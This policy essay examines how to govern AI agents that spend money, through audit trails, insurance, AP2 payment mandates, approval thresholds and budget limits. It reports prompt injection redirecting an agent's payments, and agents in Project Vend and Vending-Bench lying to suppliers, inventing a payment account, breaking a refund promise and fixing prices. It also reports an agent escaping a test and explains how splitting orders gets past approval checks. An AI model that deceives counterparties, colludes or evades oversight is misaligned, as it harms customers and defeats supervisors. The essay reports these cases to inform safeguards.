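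The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the Interstate Commerce Commission prescribe a uniform set of accounts for railways and send examiners to inspect them at any time. Railways could not keep any other accounts, and a person who deliberately made a false entry faced up to three years in prison. The commission could now compare one railway with another, though it and the railways went on arguing about how to account for worn-out equipment.

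Stock market regulators had no comparable record in 2010. No single database followed an order from the broker to the exchange, which is partly why they took nearly five months to publish their main account of the Flash Crash. In 2012 the SEC told exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. The trail covers US shares and options and records when an order arrives, where the broker sends it, whether anyone changes it, and whether it leads to a trade.

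The database costs the industry $250 million a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win*. That is a little more than half of what Knight lost in one morning. Under a 2023 funding plan, the exchanges and FINRA controlled the budget but could pass their entire share of the bill to brokers. A federal appeals court struck down the plan in July 2025 after the trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group sued. The court objected to this arrangement and to the SEC's outdated cost analysis, according to Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model*.

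The SEC moved to cut the running costs that September (Bloomberg Law, *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win*, 2025). In February 2026 it refused to immediately stop the operators from spending money they had collected under the old plan (Corso, *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*, 2026). It has since approved a two-year arrangement that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange or FINRA and the brokers on either side (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*).

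Citadel and the trade group have gone back to court, and 12 members of Congress support them in *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, 2026). The SEC is also considering funding and running the database itself, though probably not before late 2027, according to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*.

Even this expensive record doesn't cover futures, so it would have missed the sale of E-mini contracts that set off the Flash Crash. It also doesn't show why a program did what it did. To investigate an AI agent, an authority would need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions and information it had, what it was allowed to do, and who had allowed it. Mills includes traceable records of an agent's authority, actions and results among the foundations for using agents in finance. A common format would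 help, as it did with the railways, because a single purchase may involve agents from several companies.

### Insuring what AI does

Insurance can make liability more effective by ensuring there is money to pay victims, but it can also weaken the firm's incentive to be careful. If every insured bank pays the same premium, a bank that dismisses its reviewers saves their salaries and leaves the insurer to pay for the extra mistakes. Insurers can prevent this by making the firm pay part of each claim and by charging careless firms more. Fishback and Kantor report that under workers' compensation, insurers inspected mines or studied their accident records and gave safer mines lower premiums.

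Many insurers' first response to AI has been to limit what they cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general business liability policies. The wording is optional, so it doesn't show how many firms have lost cover.

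Other insurers see an opportunity in covering AI failures. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US startup that launched publicly the same year, combines insurance with a safety standard and independent tests. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced cover based on this standard.

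These insurance products are promising for tasks where a tester can quickly measure results, such as whether a chatbot answers refund questions correctly. They are less suited to long-term predictions, such as which firms will survive for five years, because the insurer would have to set a premium long before it could see whether the predictions were right.

Insurers worry most about many customers making claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing €1 million in a year. Expected claims are €10 million, or €10,000 per firm. If the failures are independent, claims will exceed €20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so €20 million is a fairly safe reserve. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. Expected claims are the same, but the insurer needs €1 billion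 in reserve.

If holding reserves costs 8% a year, each firm's premium has to be about €11,600 when failures are independent and €90,000 when they all happen together. At the higher price, most firms would go without insurance unless the law required it. An insurer could reduce the risk of simultaneous failures by covering firms that use different models, but the research on AI traders suggests that models from different companies can still make similar mistakes.

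Governments could require insurance up to an amount the market can provide and cover some of the remaining risk themselves. The United States has had a similar arrangement for nuclear power since 1957. But if firms don't pay for the government's coverage, it can encourage them to take more risks.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making firms pay for disasters their AI systems could have caused. Suppose an AI system causes €1 million of damage, and a court finds that the same conduct had a one in 1,000 chance of causing €10 billion of damage, far more than the firm could pay. The court could add €10 million in punitive damages to reflect that risk. Firms would then have a reason to prevent disasters that would bankrupt them. But courts would have to estimate very small probabilities from little evidence, and a disaster might happen without a smaller accident first.

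An insurer that can't predict how often an agent will fail can still limit the cost of each failure. For example, it could cover only agents with a fixed spending limit and refuse claims if the firm has raised the limit without telling the insurer.

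## Limits on what AI agents may buy, sell and sign

A spending limit offers protection only if something other than the agent enforces it. Technology and payment companies are therefore writing common rules that let a shop, a wallet provider and a bank check what an agent's user has allowed. Google announced one set, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its work on passkeys. The alliance plans to build shared standards from AP2 and from Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a record of what users authorise (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that AP2's current version, 0.2, is a pre-release, so details may change.

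### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a baker needs a dough mixer and tells an AI agent to buy one this week for up to €1,500. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the baker can either approve the finished order or set conditions in advance and leave the rest to the agent. The second option is new in this version.

The agent first turns the instruction into "mandates", signed digital permissions that nobody can alter without detection. It must restate what it thinks the baker wants. The baker then confirms, for example with a fingerprint, on a screen run by ordinary code instead of a language model. This is the baker's best chance to notice a misunderstanding. One mandate, sent to the shop, lists the acceptable goods and sellers. The other, sent to the firms that handle the money, limits the amount, the payee and the card. Both contain the agent's cryptographic key, so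 another agent can't use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.

The agent then searches, negotiates and assembles an order, which the shop signs to confirm that it will supply the mixer. The baker is absent, but a shop that can't tell whether the order meets the conditions can call the baker back to approve it. AP2 also advises agent providers to notify users and let them manage active mandates. This step leaves the least complete record. The signed order shows which mixer the agent chose, but AP2 doesn't require a log of the offers the agent rejected or what the sellers told it.

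To pay, the agent signs a second pair of mandates for this exact order. The baker's wallet provider checks the payment against the baker's limits before releasing a payment token, and the shop checks the order against the list of acceptable goods. Both checks run in ordinary code, which treats any condition it doesn't recognise as failed. The bank, the wallet provider or the shop can still ask the baker to confirm the payment, for instance in the bank's app. Afterwards, the shop and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

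Suppose the mixer needs a power supply that the bakery lacks. The mandates and receipts show what the baker authorised and what the shop agreed to sell. The shop should have rejected the order if the baker had allowed only models that run on an ordinary socket, but the record supports the shop if the baker had allowed any dough mixer under €1,500. AP2 provides this evidence but leaves others to decide how to settle disputes and how long to keep the records. Breeden counts disputes, liability and consent to multiple transactions among the biggest open issues for regulators and standard setters. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should deal with agents.

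In a prompt injection, someone tricks an agent by hiding instructions in text it will read, such as a product page. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* considers it infeasible to prevent such attacks and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The limits cap the baker's loss, but if a hidden instruction makes the agent choose a poor mixer for €1,490, the order still passes every check.

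### How agents buy and sell in tests

Microsoft researchers measured the quality of agents' choices in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The agents searched, exchanged messages, made offers and paid. Each customer wanted particular items, such as certain dishes from a restaurant with parking. The researchers knew every customer's wishes and every price, so they could compare each purchase with the best one available.

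The customer agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, a score of customers' gains fell from about 2,000 to 1,400 for GPT-5 and from 1,800 to 600 for Claude Sonnet 4. In tests of manipulation, prompt injection led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest seller, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack.

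These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may choose better. Nobody supervised the purchases, but a person giving final approval probably would not have noticed the first-offer bias, because they would have seen a suitable meal at a plausible price and not the better offers the agent had ignored.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs test a Claude model by having it manage a small office shop with real money. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

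An employee caught one of these mistakes, asking why the shop gave staff a discount when nearly all its customers were staff. The agent said it would end the discounts but was offering them again within days. The employee knew enough to correct the agent but had no authority over it. A rule in the payment software that blocked sales below cost would have been harder for the agent to disregard.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran shops in several cities and mostly made a profit. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic saw more benefit from fixed procedures, such as making the shop agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

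People still caught errors that both agents missed. The agents favored signing a contract for a large quantity of onions at a fixed price for later delivery, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. A spending limit might not have stopped this, because such a contract may require no payment when it is signed.

In Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), AI agents traded on behalf of 69 employees who were selling their belongings to each other. The agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Agents running on a stronger model got better deals, but the employees with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. They could judge whether a price seemed fair, but they couldn't tell what a better agent would have obtained.

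Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate with them and set prices. It is scored on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, set a record with an average of about $8,000. Andon Labs read the logs and found that the model had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers, and persuaded its rivals in the Arena to fix prices. The model may have behaved worse because it seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation. Even so, a supervisor over the loop who looked only at the balance would have seen the best result so far and no reason to intervene.

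### Approval above a threshold

People can't read every agent's logs, and Breeden called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for all agent actions. She thought agents might need more sophisticated governance and accountability rules. Instead of reviewing every action, a firm can let an agent act alone on small matters and require approval for larger ones.

In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggested that firms require human approval for large transactions, set boundaries on what agents may do, and treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". For example, a bank that did this might give an agent its own login, access only to the systems it needs, a spending limit and a named supervisor. FSB (2026) described its suggested practices as a "menu" that firms could apply in proportion to their circumstances.

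CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version, published on 15 October 2026, and now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. Policymakers had become more worried by then. CNA notes that in July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

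The FSB also dropped the phrase "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. An employee told to cut costs knows not to cancel the fire insurance, but a manager can't assume that an agent does. New tools or prompts can change what an agent does, as the FSB warns in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), so a spending limit can become too generous.

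An approval threshold lets a few people review most of what an agent spends. Suppose a company's agent places 1,000 orders a day, 950 for €20 and 50 for €2,000. If people approve only orders above €500, they review 5% of the orders but 84% of the spending. At six minutes per order, this takes five hours of work a day, compared with 100 hours for reviewing every order.

The drawback is that nobody reviews the small orders. If a fault makes the agent place every small order twice, the company wastes €19,000 a day. Checking 20 small orders at random would take two more hours and reveal this fault on the first day, though a rarer fault would take longer to find.

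An action's price can also be a poor guide to its harm. An agent might accept a free trial that turns into a three-year subscription, or send confidential data to a supplier without spending anything. The FSB's risk-based triggers can cover such cases if a firm requires approval for new suppliers, long commitments and anything it can't reverse, whatever the price.

### Splitting a purchase to avoid approval

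An agent can also get around an approval threshold by splitting an order. Suppose a hotel's agent can spend up to €1,000 per order without approval, and the hotel needs 50 chairs at €90 each. One order for €4,500 would wait a day for the manager's approval, but five orders of ten chairs, at €900 each, would go through at once. If the agent's goal is to get the chairs by Friday, it may split the order because it has found that small orders arrive sooner, without intending to evade the manager.

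AP2's *Payment Mandate* distinguishes two kinds of limit that matter here. An "amount range" applies to each payment, so a mandate that allows repeated use and caps each payment at €1,000 would accept all five orders. A "budget" applies to the total. For each new payment, the firm checking the mandate tests whether

earlier payments + this payment ≤ budget

A budget of €2,000 allows the first two orders, which total €1,800. The third would bring the total to €2,700, so the firm rejects it, and the fourth and fifth for the same reason. The agent has spent €1,800 without approval instead of €4,500. The hotel may still be left with 20 chairs it can't use without the other 30, so the manager should also receive an alert when several similar orders arrive close together.

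A cumulative spending limit requires someone to keep a running total. If two wallet providers each apply an agent's €2,000 budget but can't see each other's payments, the agent can split an order between them and buy 40 chairs for €3,600. EMVCo, the technical body behind the specifications for chip cards, published a draft framework in 2026 to address this kind of problem. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where payment firms can register, look up and update what a customer has authorised. This would make cumulative limits more reliable, but a shared record could also reveal more about what people buy, whereas the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to show each firm only the information it needs.

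The hotel also has to decide which payments to add together. A monthly cap of €1,000 per supplier wouldn't help if the agent bought ten chairs from each of five suppliers. Dakota, whose payment software supports spending limits for agents, counts payments both per payee and across all payees. It includes scheduled payments, which it counts in the period when they fall due. But under a monthly budget of €2,000, an agent could spend €1,800 on 31 March and another €1,800 on 1 April. Applying the €2,000 limit to any 30 consecutive days would prevent this.

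### Markets designed for agents

Limits on individual agents don't control what happens when many of them trade with each other. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose designing the markets themselves. They describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents do business with one another. Such an economy can arise by accident or by design, and it is more or less "permeable" depending on how much it and the human economy can affect each other. They expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless there is a change of course.

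One way to partly separate AI agents' market from the wider economy is to give the agents their own currency. Suppose companies' agents buy computing time from one another with tokens, and each company can exchange at most €10,000 worth of tokens a day. If a faulty agent sets off a crash in the price of computing time, each company's other funds are safe, and people have time to investigate before much money leaves the market. But the limit would also stop a company from converting more when it urgently needed to. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed market would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses.

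An agent also needs to know whom it is dealing with. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements that others can check. A credential might confirm which company an agent works for, or that it has completed 500 contracts without a dispute. Such a reputation gives the agent's owner something to lose. This works only if the owner can't discard a bad record by relaunching the agent under a new name, so credentials must be traceable to an identifiable person or company.

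Tomašev and colleagues think people often cannot oversee software in real time when it can make thousands of decisions in an instant. They therefore propose that automated monitors watch transactions as they happen, people handle the difficult cases, and tamper-resistant records show what occurred. In the market for computing time, software could pause an agent whose spending suddenly rose tenfold, and a person could then decide whether to let it continue. As with other AI that checks AI, people may never see a problem that the monitors miss.

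The paper proposes a framework but does not test it in a working market. It also identifies an obstacle: no single firm controls how permeable the agent economy is, so firms would have to act together. A company that confined its own agents to a sandbox would lose business to rivals whose agents could trade anywhere, and would still suffer if those agents caused a crash.

### Will firms keep their thresholds low?

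Competition could weaken approval thresholds. Suppose two hotel groups both require human approval for orders above €1,000, and approval takes a day. If one raises its limit to €10,000, its agent can accept discounts that expire within the hour, and the other group has a reason to raise its limit too, though neither has to abolish human approval. If no serious mistake came to light for a long time, each increase would look reasonable, even if the unchecked orders contained mistakes that nobody had found.

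This argument is based on firms' incentives, since firms don't generally publish their approval thresholds. But the FSB acknowledges the competitive pressure. In its final report, it tells firms to consider the risks of not adopting AI, including "reduced competitiveness", according to PYMNTS. It also asks each firm to define its own triggers for approval, so two banks can follow the same advice and set very different limits.

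A common minimum would stop firms from competing in this way, but the financial industry is wary of fixed rules. In its response to the draft, the industry group GFMA (2026) argued that authorities should not turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements. A single threshold in euros would suit few firms, because an order that is trivial for a large bank could ruin a bakery. The practices may still become a loose minimum. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors.

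Technical standards could set another kind of minimum. The FIDO Alliance could require every mandate for repeated purchases to include a total budget and an early expiry date, both of which AP2 now leaves optional. Wallet providers would then reject mandates without them, so a firm couldn't gain speed by leaving them out, though it could still set a very high budget.

EU payment rules show how regulators can limit the thresholds themselves. Since 2019, payment firms have had to verify customers in two independent ways, such as a password and a code sent to their phone, before most online payments. A firm can skip this for payments of up to €30, but only until the skipped payments add up to €100 or the customer has made five in a row. It can also skip the check for larger card payments that it judges to be low-risk, up to a limit that depends on its fraud rate:

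| Highest fraud rate allowed | Largest card payment without the check |
|---|---|
| 0.13% | €100 |
| 0.06% | €250 |
| 0.01% | €500 |

A similar rule for agents would let a firm raise its approval threshold only after its error rate had fallen, and require the firm to lower it again if errors increased. The firm would need a different way to measure errors, because customers usually report fraud when they see it on their statements, but few would notice that an agent had ignored a better offer. It would have to give reviewers a random sample of the purchases the agent made without approval, along with the offers the agent had turned down.
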